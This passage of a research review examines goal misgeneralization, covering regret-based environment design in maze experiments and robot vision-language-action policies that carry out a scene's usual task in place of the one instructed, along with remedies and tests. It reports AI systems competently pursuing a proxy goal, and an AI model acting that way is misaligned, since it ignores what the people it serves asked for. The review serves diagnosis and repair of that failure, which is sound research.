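That share is tiny in absolute terms. The two cheese experiments used 200 million training steps in runs of 128 steps. If every run used a new level, a generator at the lowest share would have produced about 1.6 million levels, of which only about 16 would be distinguishing. Domain randomization would use each of those 16 once. ACCEL could keep and copy them, then train on the copies as long as the agent did badly in them.

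Brown and Young suggest that much longer training might make agents depend less on whichever features their networks learn most readily. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested longer training with domain randomization in *cheese on a dish*. At a share of 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower shares, they still performed worse after 1,500 million steps than agents trained with most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million. The regret-based methods also run the simulator to search for levels, and each training run took about twice as long, but the extra simulation does not seem to explain their advantage in that maze.

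The thresholds also depended on how the researchers presented the maze to the network. In *cheese on a dish*, they gave the network the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once to make the dish easier to learn. When they gave each position once, every method was fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. The extra copies made domain randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods. Engineers can't treat the 1% or 10% from these mazes as a rule for robots, because the share of distinguishing levels needed will depend on how easy the proxy is to learn.

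A good average score could also hide poor performance in particular situations. For *cheese in the corner*, the researchers fixed one maze and one starting square and moved the cheese through 122 positions. Agents trained with stronger methods succeeded at more positions, but some still had blind spots, positions where they reliably did worse. The policy described by the theorem would have no large losses of this kind, so these training runs had not produced it.

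### When the regret estimate is wrong

In *keys and chests*, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomization. The estimate treats the agent's best past score as the best score possible, and this fails if the agent has never done well.

Suppose a perfect policy could earn 2.8 points in a level with three chests, but the agent spends so long collecting keys that it has never earned more than 2. If it usually earns 2, its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 0.8, and the algorithm discards the level as mastered. The agent is more likely to get a high score by luck in ordinary levels, which have more chests, so the estimates can steer the algorithm away from the levels that would correct the agent's goal. ACCEL probably made this worse by copying the wrong levels and filling its store with variations of them. ACCEL succeeded in the same maze when it used the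 exact best possible scores instead of estimates.

Computing exact regret requires a program that can solve the level, and engineers who had such a program for a real warehouse would have less need to train a policy. *Dreaming in Code* describes exact regret as intractable in complex environments for this reason. The practical approximations are also weak outside mazes with keys. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues studied how existing methods select training environments and found that these approximations do not correlate with regret.

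Researchers are still working on better estimates of regret, as in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026). Another response is to replace regret with "learnability", as *Dreaming in Code* does. This score favours levels the agent sometimes solves but has not mastered. Nobody had tested learnability against goal misgeneralization when Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote, and it might not help. A robot that always goes to the door never succeeds when the blue pallet has moved, so a score based on occasional success would rate that scene as low as an impossible one, and training might leave it out. Some randomness in the robot's behaviour could prevent this by producing a few correct deliveries.

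Faults in the simulated physics could cause a further problem in sim-to-real training. If a fault once gave the robot an impossibly high score in some scene, the practical estimate would keep that score as the target. The scene would then always seem to have high regret, and the algorithm might keep training the robot to exploit the fault. The maze experiments had no such faults, so they don't show how often this would happen.

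### When training contains no conflict at all

Prioritized level replay can't help if α is exactly zero, because it only repeats levels the training mix has produced. ACCEL can't either if its changes never turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. Both failed at α = 0 in the main experiments. The theorem still holds, because it assumes the adversary can choose any level the simulator can represent, but these algorithms could not reach the distinguishing levels.

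Abdel Sadek and colleagues then gave ACCEL a wider set of changes. In one version, the last change to each copied level moved the cheese to a random square, or made either the keys or the chests scarce with equal probability. With these changes, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing levels and could prevent goal misgeneralization even when the original training mix contained none. This worked with both the practical estimate of regret and the exact one.

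A weaker version also moved the cheese but usually put it back in the corner, so new distinguishing levels appeared only as often as they did in the training mix. It did worse than the ACCEL used in the main experiments, which never moved the cheese but kept all its copies of distinguishing levels. Copying existing distinguishing levels was more useful than occasionally creating new ones.

For the warehouse, this means someone has to let the program change the pallet's position. They don't then need to suspect that the robot has learned to go to the door, or decide how often the pallet should move. If the program can change only friction, load and lighting, it will never find a scene in which the robot goes to the wrong pallet. Automatic domain randomization has the same limit.

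### What has to be true for a robot

The guarantee covers only the levels the adversary can produce. A simulator may be unable to represent a worker who asks the robot to stop, or a label corrected by hand. If only such cases would reveal that the robot's goal is wrong, its regret in simulation can be zero.

The reward also has to be right in the levels where the goals conflict. If it is wrong there, a regret-based method could do more damage than a random one. Suppose the robot is rewarded for deliveries counted by a weight sensor next to the door. A robot that correctly follows the blue pallet then has its highest regret in the scenes where the pallet has moved, and an adversary would train it on those scenes until it went to the door instead. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in such cases.

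They also assumed in the main theorem that the policy can see everything about the level, which was true in the mazes but is rarely true for a robot. Suppose a parcel's destination is behind one of two identical doors and the robot has time to open only one. The robot will fail half the time whatever it does, so its regret over such scenes is 0.5. If it also takes 40% of parcels to the wrong pallet whenever the pallets have moved, its regret there is only 0.4. The adversary therefore keeps choosing scenes with the two doors, where the robot has nothing left to learn, and the robot keeps taking parcels to the wrong pallet.

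*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* describes this kind of stagnation and proposes a refinement that keeps improving the policy in the remaining levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that this refinement might help when they extend their theorem to partial observation, where the guarantee weakens by the difference between the unavoidable regret in the adversary's levels and in the deployment levels.

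All the experiments used one type of network in mazes of 169 squares. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the approach to benefit from progress in AI, because a more capable learning system should make an adversary that is better at finding or constructing rare conflicts. This is plausible, and a better adversary might also help to estimate regret. But it would not correct a faulty reward or add missing situations to the simulator, and the maze experiments don't show how much more computation the approach would need for a robot that learns from camera images.

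### How much harm a given regret represents

Low average regret is an encouraging sign about a robot's goal, but high average regret can mean different things. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that measures based on the best achievable score cannot distinguish disappointing performance from performance that does damage. One of their examples is Abdel Sadek and colleagues' use of regret.

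They propose two other points of comparison. The baseline value V<sup>∅</sup> is what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value V<sup>⊥</sup> is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want, such as a world whose contents someone has shuffled at random. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

$$V\le \eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\varnothing}$$

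At η = 1, the agent has done as much damage as wiping out everything that people had arranged to their liking.

Imagine a warehouse worth 10 without a robot and 0 if its contents were in random order. One robot could have raised the value to 30 but raises it to 20. Another could have raised the value to 12 but disorders the stock and lowers it to 2. Both have a regret of 10, but only the second robot leaves the warehouse worse off than having no robot, and its performance is catastrophic to degree 0.8.

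This objection applies more when regret is high than when the theorem's guarantee holds. If a robot can leave the warehouse as it would have been with no robot, the best achievable value is at least that baseline, so a regret of at most 0.02 means the robot does at most 0.02 worse than no robot. But training did not always achieve regret that low in practice, and the mazes contained nothing for the mouse to damage, so a mouse that went to the wrong place and missed its cheese scored the same as if it had stood still.

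## Robots that carry out the wrong task competently

Roboticists have begun to report that robot arms fail in much the same way as the mouse that misses its cheese in a maze. The failure appears in vision-language-action models, which are policies that act on camera images and written instructions. When given a new instruction in a familiar scene, these policies often do the task that usually goes with that scene instead, and do it well.

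Most of these policies learned by imitation. Demonstrators carried out tasks with written instructions, and training adjusted each policy until its movements matched theirs. There was no reward function, but the demonstrators followed the instructions, so the training signal was as correct as the rewards in the mazes.

### When the scene gives the task away

Recording demonstrations takes a lot of work, so people usually set up one scene and repeat one task in it many times. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, argue that this leaves the instruction with almost nothing to do. If every scene with a cabinet comes with "open the cabinet", a policy can tell from the picture what to do. They write the ideal policy as

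$$\pi(a\mid v,\ell)=p(a\mid v)\,\frac{p(\ell\mid a,v)}{p(\ell\mid v)}$$

Here v is the image, ℓ is the instruction and a is the movement. The first factor, p(a | v), is how likely a demonstrator is to make that movement in that scene, whatever the instruction. The fraction is how much more likely the instruction becomes once we also know the movement. If the scene already determines the instruction, the top and bottom of the fraction are both close to 1, and the best policy is p(a | v), which does not use language.

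The same point holds in terms of information. Given the scene, an instruction and a movement can share no more information than there was uncertainty about the instruction:

$$I(\ell;a\mid v)\le H(\ell\mid v)$$

When each scene has only one instruction, the right-hand side is zero, however many demonstrations there are.

Lian and colleagues trained a model with its instructions blanked out and tested it 50 times on each of 24 simulated tabletop tasks. It succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a model of the same design trained with instructions. Ignoring the instructions would therefore have lowered the second model's success rate by only about three percentage points, so training put little pressure on it to follow them. This doesn't prove that the second model ignored its instructions.

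They repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. In three of its four suites, each scene has a single task, and the model scored 97.8%, 98.8% and 92.0% with instructions and 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0% without them. In the fourth, LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share the same scene. The model scored 97.4% with instructions and 9.8% without them, which is about what guessing among ten equally common tasks would give.

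Varied scenes didn't remove the shortcut. On two large collections of real robot data, the model without instructions reached a training error of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the full model. Lian and colleagues call these errors comparable. The first is about 60% higher, but the model had clearly learned a good deal from images alone. It then almost never succeeded in a simulator where everything looked different.

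### A new instruction in a familiar scene

A blank instruction shows what a policy can do without language. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests what a policy does when the instruction conflicts with the task that usually went with the scene. It uses new instructions for 50 tasks in LIBERO's familiar layouts. Each task is possible in its scene, but the fine-tuning demonstrations rarely or never showed it there. Some tasks name an object that had only been part of the background, and 15 use objects that were absent from fine-tuning. The researchers ran each task 50 times per model and counted how often the gripper touched the named object and how often the robot finished the task. They also counted both for the scene's usual task.

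Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, made a smaller change. They replaced only the name of the object to pick up, and kept the scene, the robot's starting position and the rest of the instruction the same. Every newly named object was visible and within reach, and in simulation every one also appeared in the training set. They tested four models in the ten scenes of LIBERO-Object and two of them on a real robot in six scenes. Two of the four models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, also learn to predict how the scene will look, which might have been expected to tie their movements more closely to what is in front of them.

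In the table, "went for" means that the gripper touched the object in the first study, and that the robot made a committed approach or attempt in the second.

| Study | Model | Went for instructed object | Went for usual object | Completed instructed task | Completed usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, simulation | OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| | π<sub>0</sub> | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
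| | π<sub>0.5</sub> | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| | X-VLA | 37.3% | 56.1% | 13.8% | 39.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues, simulation | π<sub>0.5</sub> | 13.0% | 86.5% | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% | 0.5% | 90.9% |
| | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 84.4% |
| Jiang and colleagues, real robot | π<sub>0.5</sub> | 10.8% | 80.8% | 5.8% | 74.2% |
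| | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% | 3.3% | 90.8% |

Every model went for the usual object more often than the one in the instruction, and most usually went on to complete the wrong task. Learning to predict future images didn't help. Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem, because the first three models in the table succeed on 94% to 97% of LIBERO trials with their original instructions.

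Fang and colleagues also tested π<sub>0.5</sub> on a real arm, with ten trials per instruction. In most scenes, they had fine-tuned it on 20 demonstrations of one task and one demonstration each of two others. One scene had three identical white cups in a row, and the 20 demonstrations all took the middle one. The robot took the middle cup in 8 of 10 trials when told to take the left one, and in 7 of 10 when told to take the right one. A policy that always took the middle cup would have matched 20 of the 22 demonstrations.

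In another scene, the usual task was to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When told only to put the apple on the tray, the robot added the banana anyway in 8 of 10 trials. But it didn't always revert to the usual task. In a scene with cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta on the table, Coke was the usual target, yet when asked for the Fanta, the robot went for it in 9 of 10 trials.

The Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025) came across a similar failure in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, while testing whether a video model that generates what a robot's cameras would see could replace some hardware testing. They compared the model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials, using eight versions of a robot policy and five tasks. The harder tests added a coloured cloth, a distracting soft toy or a new object to pick up. For the strongest policy,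 the video model predicted that distractors would lower success least and a new target object most, and the real trials largely matched this ranking.

In many of the generated videos where the policy failed with a new target, it steered to something more familiar. In one example, the robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but approached a banana. This is weaker evidence than the cups because it comes from generated video, and because the policy had never trained on the brush, so the robot may not have recognized it.

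### When the instruction becomes the shortcut

A policy can also depend on the instruction and still go to the wrong place. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five LIBERO-Object tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. In one test they kept the instruction but swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. Five of the models closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had stood in training, even though another object was now there. The sixth, π<sub>0.5</sub>, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials.

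The robot may go to a certain spot because the scene looks familiar, or because it takes the word "milk" to mean the place where the milk used to be. To test which explanation was right, the researchers kept the scene the same and asked for a different object. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA still went to the scene's usual spot. But π<sub>0</sub>, π<sub>0</sub>-FAST and, in most trials, π<sub>0.5</sub> went to where the newly requested object had stood during training. The warehouse robot that learned "blue" as the name of the pallet by the door would fail in the same way as the π models.

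The result for π<sub>0.5</sub> seems to conflict with the finding by Jiang and colleagues that the model mostly kept to the scene's usual object. The two groups used different sets of scenes and requests, which may fully explain the conflict. The usual object may also have sometimes stood where the requested one had stood in training. A robot that went to the remembered place would then pick up the usual object, and counting which objects the robot picked up would not, on its own, show why.

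Zhang and colleagues then examined how the instruction affects movement inside π<sub>0.5</sub>. The instruction can reach the parts of the network that produce movements either directly or through the parts that process the image. The researchers blocked each route in turn and tested the robot with moved objects. They used a stricter count of successful reaches, which gave 29 in 200 trials with neither route blocked.

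The robot never reached the moved object when the route through the image was blocked, but it did so 64 times when the direct route was blocked. So π<sub>0.5</sub> could find the object and use its location to guide the arm, but the direct route usually sent the arm back to the object's old place. With π<sub>0</sub>, the robot never reached the moved object when either route was blocked.

When objects were in their usual places, π<sub>0.5</sub> reached the correct one in 199 of 200 trials, even with the direct route blocked. In training, locating the milk and going to its usual place had produced the same movement, so training had not favored one strategy over the other.

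### Is this goal misgeneralization?

These papers describe shortcuts, counterfactual failures and a grounding gap, but much of the behaviour also fits the term goal misgeneralization. The intended goal is to do what the instruction says, and the proxy goal is to do what usually happens in the scene. When a new instruction is given in a familiar scene, the two goals require different actions, and a robot that has learned the proxy goal skilfully carries out the wrong task.

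The harder question is whether the robot could have done the right task with a little further tuning, as Shah and colleagues require. Several results suggest that it often could:

- Fang and colleagues removed the usual object from 15 tasks and kept the same instructions. Averaged over three models, the share of trials in which the robot touched the named object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and completed tasks doubled from 20.0% to 40.0%.
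- With the three cups, every target was the same kind of cup on the same table. It is hard to believe that a robot can pick up the middle one and lacks the skill to pick up the one beside it.
- Zhang and colleagues more than doubled π<sub>0.5</sub>'s success with moved objects by adjusting its calculations as it ran, without any training.

But the first result also counts against blaming every failure on the usual object, because the robots still failed 60% of the time without it. OpenVLA-OFT completed only 14.4% of its tasks, so most of its failures there must have had another cause. The comparison is also imperfect, because a robot that grabs objects at random will pick the right one more often when there are fewer of them.

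Many of these failures could reasonably be called failures of capability rather than goal misgeneralization. A vision-language-action model that picks up the wrong bottle may have a problem with language grounding, the ability to link a word to the thing it refers to. Perhaps it would follow the instruction if it could identify the right bottle. Its failure would then be like that of a warehouse robot that misreads its labels.

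Jiang and colleagues tested one version of this explanation. They trained simple classifiers on the internal states of two of their models, and these identified the currently named object almost perfectly, even though the robots usually went for a different one. This rules out the idea that the name fails to reach the models' internal states. However, those states came from the words of the instruction, so the result doesn't show that the network had linked the name to the correct object on the table.

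The blocking experiment is better evidence, because it shows that information about the object's location affected what π<sub>0.5</sub> did. Zhang and colleagues also measured which parts of the image the network attended to when processing an object's name. This attention generally followed an object to its new place in π<sub>0.5</sub>, but not in π<sub>0</sub>. Even in π<sub>0.5</sub>, it showed little preference for the right bottle when the name was "BBQ sauce". The outward behaviour was almost the same in all these cases.

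It is also unclear whether the robots pursue a goal or just replay a movement. An arm that closes on a spot where the milk used to be could be doing either. But Fang and colleagues varied the objects' positions between trials on the real robot. In 3 of the 10 trials that asked for mustard, the robot instead picked up the usual roll of tape, which a fixed movement would probably have missed.

The instruction also has some influence on the goal, even in a scene that usually calls for one particular task. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the object names in LIBERO-Object instructions with random nouns, π<sub>0.5</sub> still completed the usual task 96.6% of the time, down from 98.2%. When they replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, the rate fell to 64.9%.

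"Goal misgeneralization" therefore seems right for a robot that can find and pick up the named object but goes elsewhere. The cases of the three cups and of π<sub>0.5</sub>'s better-recognized objects come closest to this. For π<sub>0</sub> with moved objects, and for the Gemini policy with an unfamiliar brush, poor grounding is at least as good an explanation. A robot with either problem would benefit from training scenes in which several instructions are possible. The quicker fixes differ, though, because giving the instruction more weight can't help much if the robot doesn't know what the instruction refers to.

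### Getting robots to follow the instruction

The most direct remedy is to record other tasks in the same scene, which Lian and colleagues call the fundamental long-term solution. Fang and colleagues tested this on a small scale by adding none, one or two demonstrations of each of four alternative tasks to 20 demonstrations of the usual task. The robot succeeded at the alternatives in 3, 8 and 22 of 40 real trials, respectively. The improvement was uneven across tasks. Reaching for the right-hand cup went from 0 successes in 10 to 3 and then 2, while putting a cup in a basket went from 0 to 2 to 8. Someone also has to think of the alternatives and record them, and users will always ask for things that nobody demonstrated.

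#### Strengthening the instruction

Fang and colleagues also propose a method that leaves the trained policy as it is. At each step, the program computes the movement the policy would make with the instruction and the movement it would make from the image alone, then exaggerates the difference:

$$a=a_{\text{image}}+\omega\,(a_{\text{instruction}}-a_{\text{image}})$$

If the image alone would send the arm towards the middle cup and the instruction shifts the movement 2 cm to the left, setting ω = 1.5 increases the shift to 3 cm. On the simulated tasks, this guidance raised the share of trials in which π<sub>0.5</sub> touched the named object from 30.8% to 40.5%, and the share in which it completed the task from 13.2% to 16.8%. When the researchers trained a separate network to supply the image-only movement, the figures were 46.3% and 21.7%. The guidance also added to the benefit of extra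 demonstrations. With two for each alternative, it raised successes on the real robot from 22 to 30 out of 40.

Despite these gains, the robot failed most of the simulated tasks. It also took the middle cup in 7 of the 10 trials in which it was told to take the left one. A larger ω makes the arm less accurate, and the extra computation raised the time per decision from 80 to about 130 milliseconds. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that guidance can't supply a skill the policy lacks.

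Strengthening the instruction can backfire if the robot is using the instruction itself as a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues tried the simpler version of this guidance on tasks with moved objects. Successful reaches for a can of alphabet soup fell from 21 in 50 to 5 in 50, mostly because the arm went to the butter, which was now in the soup's old place. Success on the original LIBERO tasks also fell, from 96.7% to 87.7%.

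The paper's method strengthens the effect of the network's route through the image and subtracts the effect of the direct route. On LIBERO-Object tasks with moved objects, this raised the share of trials in which π<sub>0.5</sub> reached the right object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and raised success from 16.6% to 40.8%. π<sub>0.5</sub> reached the milk in 46 of 50 trials, up from none. The method lost little on the original tasks, where success was 95.2%.

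The method is limited by the network's ability to locate the object. It did not help with the BBQ sauce. In another set of tests, the arm reached only half of the objects that had moved more than 30 cm, up from 24%. This rose to 81% when the researchers supplied the true direction to the object instead of the network's estimate, so the arm could often make the movement when given the correct direction. The researchers tuned the method on some of the starting positions later used in the evaluation, which may inflate the results slightly.

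#### Changing the training

Lian and colleagues change the training objective instead. Their method trains the policy both with and without access to the instruction, and adds a term that favours internal representations of the action that predict the instruction better than the image alone does. It needs no new demonstrations and no extra computation once the robot is running. Across four simulated tasks, with 480 trials each, average success rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. On a real arm picking up and placing vegetables, successes rose from 71 to 97 out of 120.

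Both results are success rates, so they don't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right object and how much from handling it better. The researchers also note that picking and placing is a simple skill. Their method can only make better use of the instructions in the data, and they still recommend collecting scenes with several possible tasks.

Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, address new combinations of familiar steps. A robot trained on demonstrations of putting a yellow cube on a yellow plate and a green cube on a green plate may then be told to put the yellow cube on the green plate. It knows how to pick up the yellow cube and how to place a cube on the green plate, but it tends to repeat a combination from training. The researchers pair an existing image with a new instruction of this kind. No demonstration shows the right movement for that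 pair, because the same step needs different movements when objects are in different places.

Their solution is to have the network represent the step it should be doing separately from what the scene looks like. They train it by combining the step representation from the new pair with the scene from a real demonstration of that step, then comparing the predicted movement with the demonstrator's. The network therefore has to derive the step from the new instruction. They call this skill alignment, and report that it improved success on new combinations for three models in simulation and one on a real robot, while success on the old combinations stayed high.

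Skill alignment requires a demonstration of every step, and tasks that all follow the same order, such as picking and then placing. It also relies on another AI model to mark where each step begins and ends in the recordings. It could teach a robot to put the yellow cube on the green plate, but not to hand the cube to someone if no demonstration showed that.

### A test with four cells

The studies suggest that engineers can test a robot's skills and its goal in one experiment by varying the physics and the goal cues independently. The physics is either familiar or changed, for example with heavier objects, a slippery table or a slower gripper. For a policy trained in simulation, the real robot can serve as the changed condition. The goal cues either agree, as when the instruction names the scene's usual object, or conflict, as when it names another object that the robot can handle.

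In every trial, the engineers record whether the robot completed the instructed task and which object it went for first. The table shows possible results, with invented numbers. The first number in each cell is the percentage of trials in which the robot completed the task, and the second is the percentage in which it first went for the instructed object.

| What the robot does | Familiar physics, cues agree | Changed physics, cues agree | Familiar physics, cues conflict | Changed physics, cues conflict |
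|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the instruction and copes with the physics | 95 / 98 | 90 / 97 | 94 / 97 | 89 / 96 |
| Goes for the usual object and copes with the physics | 95 / 98 | 90 / 97 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 |
| Follows the instruction but struggles with the physics | 95 / 98 | 40 / 95 | 94 / 97 | 38 / 94 |
| Follows the instruction but can't handle the other objects | 95 / 98 | 90 / 97 | 10 / 95 | 8 / 94 |
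| Follows the instruction only when the physics is familiar | 95 / 98 | 90 / 97 | 94 / 97 | 30 / 35 |

An ordinary sim-to-real test fills only the first two columns, where four of the five robots have identical results. The third column exposes the robot that goes for the usual object, but its success rate is similar to that of the robot that can't handle the other objects, so the second number is needed to tell them apart. The fourth cell is necessary because the last robot passes when either the physics or the instruction changes, and returns to the usual object only when both do.

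If the second number is low, the engineers need to know where the robot went instead. A robot that consistently takes the usual object has a proxy goal or a grounding problem that looks like one. One that tries everything on the table probably hasn't learned what the word means. Removing the usual object, as Fang and colleagues did, helps show whether the robot can do the instructed task when nothing competes with it. Moving the objects, as Zhang and colleagues did, shows whether the robot is heading for an object or a location.

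Each object should be the usual target in some training scenes and the conflicting one in others. Otherwise the test has the same problem as the one with the pink brush, where the object and the request were both unfamiliar. Running more trials also gives a more precise estimate of how often the robot chooses wrongly. If it goes for the wrong cup in 8 of 10 trials, the true rate could plausibly be from about 44% to 97%. With 40 of 50, the range narrows to about 66% to 90%.

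None of these studies fills all four cells, but one experiment by Jiang and colleagues comes close. They ran 50 simulated two-armed tasks 100 times each, in a plain version and a version with randomized backgrounds, clutter, lighting, table height and camera position. With the original instructions, FastWAM completed 91.9% of the plain trials and 91.8% of the randomized ones, which is an excellent result for robustness. They then replaced the object names in the instructions with random nouns such as "volcano" or "trophy". FastWAM still completed the original task in 81.6% of the plain trials and 76.6% of the randomized ones.

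The random nouns gave the robot no correct alternative, and the randomization changed how things looked more than how they moved. A fuller test would name another object on the table and also change the physics. Even so, the robot lost a tenth of a point when its surroundings changed, and it did the same task three times out of four when the instruction named something else. These results are strong evidence that the robot is robust, but very little evidence that it is doing what people ask.

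## Other tools that serve both fields, and what each needs before it helps with goals

Engineers can't always train a robot on scenes with several possible instructions. Other tools for dealing with new settings can also help with goals, but each first needs something extra, usually a situation where the intended goal and the proxy call for different actions, or a person who knows which goal is right.

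### Features that predict equally well everywhere

A network that learns from photographs of cows in green pastures and camels in deserts may learn to label green landscapes as cows. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Invariant Risk Minimization* to introduce a training method that looks for features whose relation to the right answer stays the same across several datasets, called environments. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand in pasture and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass varies, so the method should discard it and rely on features such as a cow's shape, which is an equally good clue in both countries.

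For sim-to-real transfer, engineers could treat each version of the simulator as an environment, so that the network learns to ignore details that depend on how a particular version draws the scene. The practical form of the method minimizes

$$\sum_e \Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here R<sup>e</sup>(Φ) is the error of the network Φ in environment e. The second term multiplies the network's output by a number w, which is fixed at 1, and measures how quickly the error would change with w. A network that relies on grass would do better with one value of w in the first country and another in the second, so the second term penalizes it. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

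Suppose a warehouse robot learns to predict which pallet is the right destination, and the blue pallet is always right. If the blue pallet is by the door in 80% of scenes in one simulated building and 90% in another, the door is a more reliable clue in one building than in the other, so the method penalizes relying on it. If the blue pallet is by the door in every scene of both buildings, the door predicts the destination perfectly and there is no penalty. There is also no penalty if the figure is 90% in both buildings, even though a tenth of the scenes distinguish the goal of reaching the blue pallet from the goal of reaching the pallet by the door. Ordinary training error would still favour colour in that case, but the method would add nothing.

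Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits, which the network had to sort into low and high. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the shape of the digit predicted the label only 75% of the time. They also coloured the digits red or green. Colour predicted the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) reports that ordinary training did worse than chance on the test because the network had relied on colour. The network trained with the invariant method did worse in training, but relied less on colour and did better on the test.

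Later results are less encouraging. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) split another set of coloured digits into environments in two ways, and the method did no better than ordinary training with either split. Turning the images grey solved the problem completely, but this requires knowing that colour is the misleading cue. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also points out that the original proof for the practical method covers only a specialized linear family of environments, and Arjovsky and colleagues say they could not extend their guarantee to nonlinear networks.

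### Adversaries that can move the goal cue

An adversary that shoves a robot tests its balance. To test the robot's goal, the adversary has to move the blue pallet or change the label, and look for failures that a better policy would have avoided, as regret-based environment design does.

Even this may not be enough for the coloured digits. Suppose an adversary can choose only how much training data comes from each environment. In any mixture of the two, colour predicts the label at least 80% of the time and shape predicts it 75% of the time, so the network still does better by using colour. Arjovsky and colleagues make the general point that training for the worst environment amounts to training on a weighted average of the environments. Their own method can do more here because it uses the change from 80% to 90% as evidence that colour is unreliable. But an adversary that could construct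 images in which colour was usually wrong would not need that evidence.

### Friction leaves traces, but the intended goal may not

Adaptive policies like those of Iannotta and colleagues estimate friction and load while the robot runs. The estimator's input is a set of recent transitions, each consisting of a state, the robot's action and the next state.

The list of inputs doesn't include the reward. Consider two warehouses with identical floors, loads and layouts. One manager wants parcels on the blue pallet and the other wants them on whichever pallet is by the door. If the same policy drives the robot in both, any record of movements τ is equally probable under either manager's goal g. Bayes' rule,

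$$P(g\mid\tau)\propto P(\tau\mid g)\,P(g)$$

then leaves the probability of each goal where it started. A better estimator would measure friction more accurately, but would still have no evidence about the goal.

In one version, Iannotta and colleagues train the estimator on the policy's loss, so the training reward influences which facts the estimator learns to extract. But once the robot is in use, the estimator still receives only movements. Engineers could add the latest rewards to its inputs, but in a real building there is often nobody to supply them. A policy may also fail to use them, as the sphere-following agent did.

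A person's instructions or corrections can supply the missing evidence if the policy has learned to use them, which many vision-language-action models have not.

### Treating the reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the reward a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as a definition of it, because designers write rewards with particular situations in mind and the rewards may be wrong in others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed the method for misspecified rewards, but the same calculation can show which goals remain possible when the reward is correct in every training situation.

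Their central assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour, by the designers' own standards, in the environment they have in mind. The robot starts with a probability P(w) for each possible intended reward w, and updates it after receiving the written reward w̃:

$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\propto\frac{\exp\left(\beta\,w^{\top}\phi_{\tilde w}\right)}{Z(w)}\,P(w),\qquad Z(w)=\int\exp\left(\beta\,w^{\top}\phi_{v}\right)dv$$

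The list φ<sub>w̃</sub> describes what the robot would do in the training environment if it planned with the written reward, for example how many squares of grass it would cross. The product w<sup>⊤</sup>φ<sub>w̃</sub> scores that behaviour according to w, and β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same quantity over every reward v the designer could have written. Dividing by Z(w) means w gains probability only if the written reward scores well under w compared with the alternatives.

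Suppose one candidate goal in the warehouse gives a point for a delivery to the blue pallet, and the other for a delivery to the pallet by the door. If these are always the same pallet, both goals give every possible behaviour the same score, so the calculation leaves their probabilities at, say, 50% each, even if the engineers wrote "blue pallet" in the reward program. Now suppose the engineers also had in mind a scene where the two pallets differ, they could have written either reward, and β is 3. Writing "blue pallet" then raises the probability of that goal to about 95%, because the odds become e³, or about 20 to 1.

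The robot then has to act on its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it draw a sample of possible rewards and choose the path that does best under the worst reward in the sample. In their experiments, a robot had to reach a target on a map. The training maps contained grass and dirt, and the test maps also contained lava, which the designer had forgotten. Since no training map included lava, a reward that penalized it was as probable as the one the designer wrote, and the cautious robot avoided it. This worked even when the robot had no label for lava and received 50 raw measurements for each square. All the methods did worse when a classifier trained only on the safe kinds of terrain first sorted the squares, partly because it sometimes labeled lava as the target.

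This kind of caution also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. In the pallet example, caution doesn't help the robot choose. Once the blue pallet has moved, a delivery to either pallet is worth nothing under one of the two goals, so both deliveries have the same worst case as leaving the parcel where it is. The robot would have to ask the designer, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be essential.

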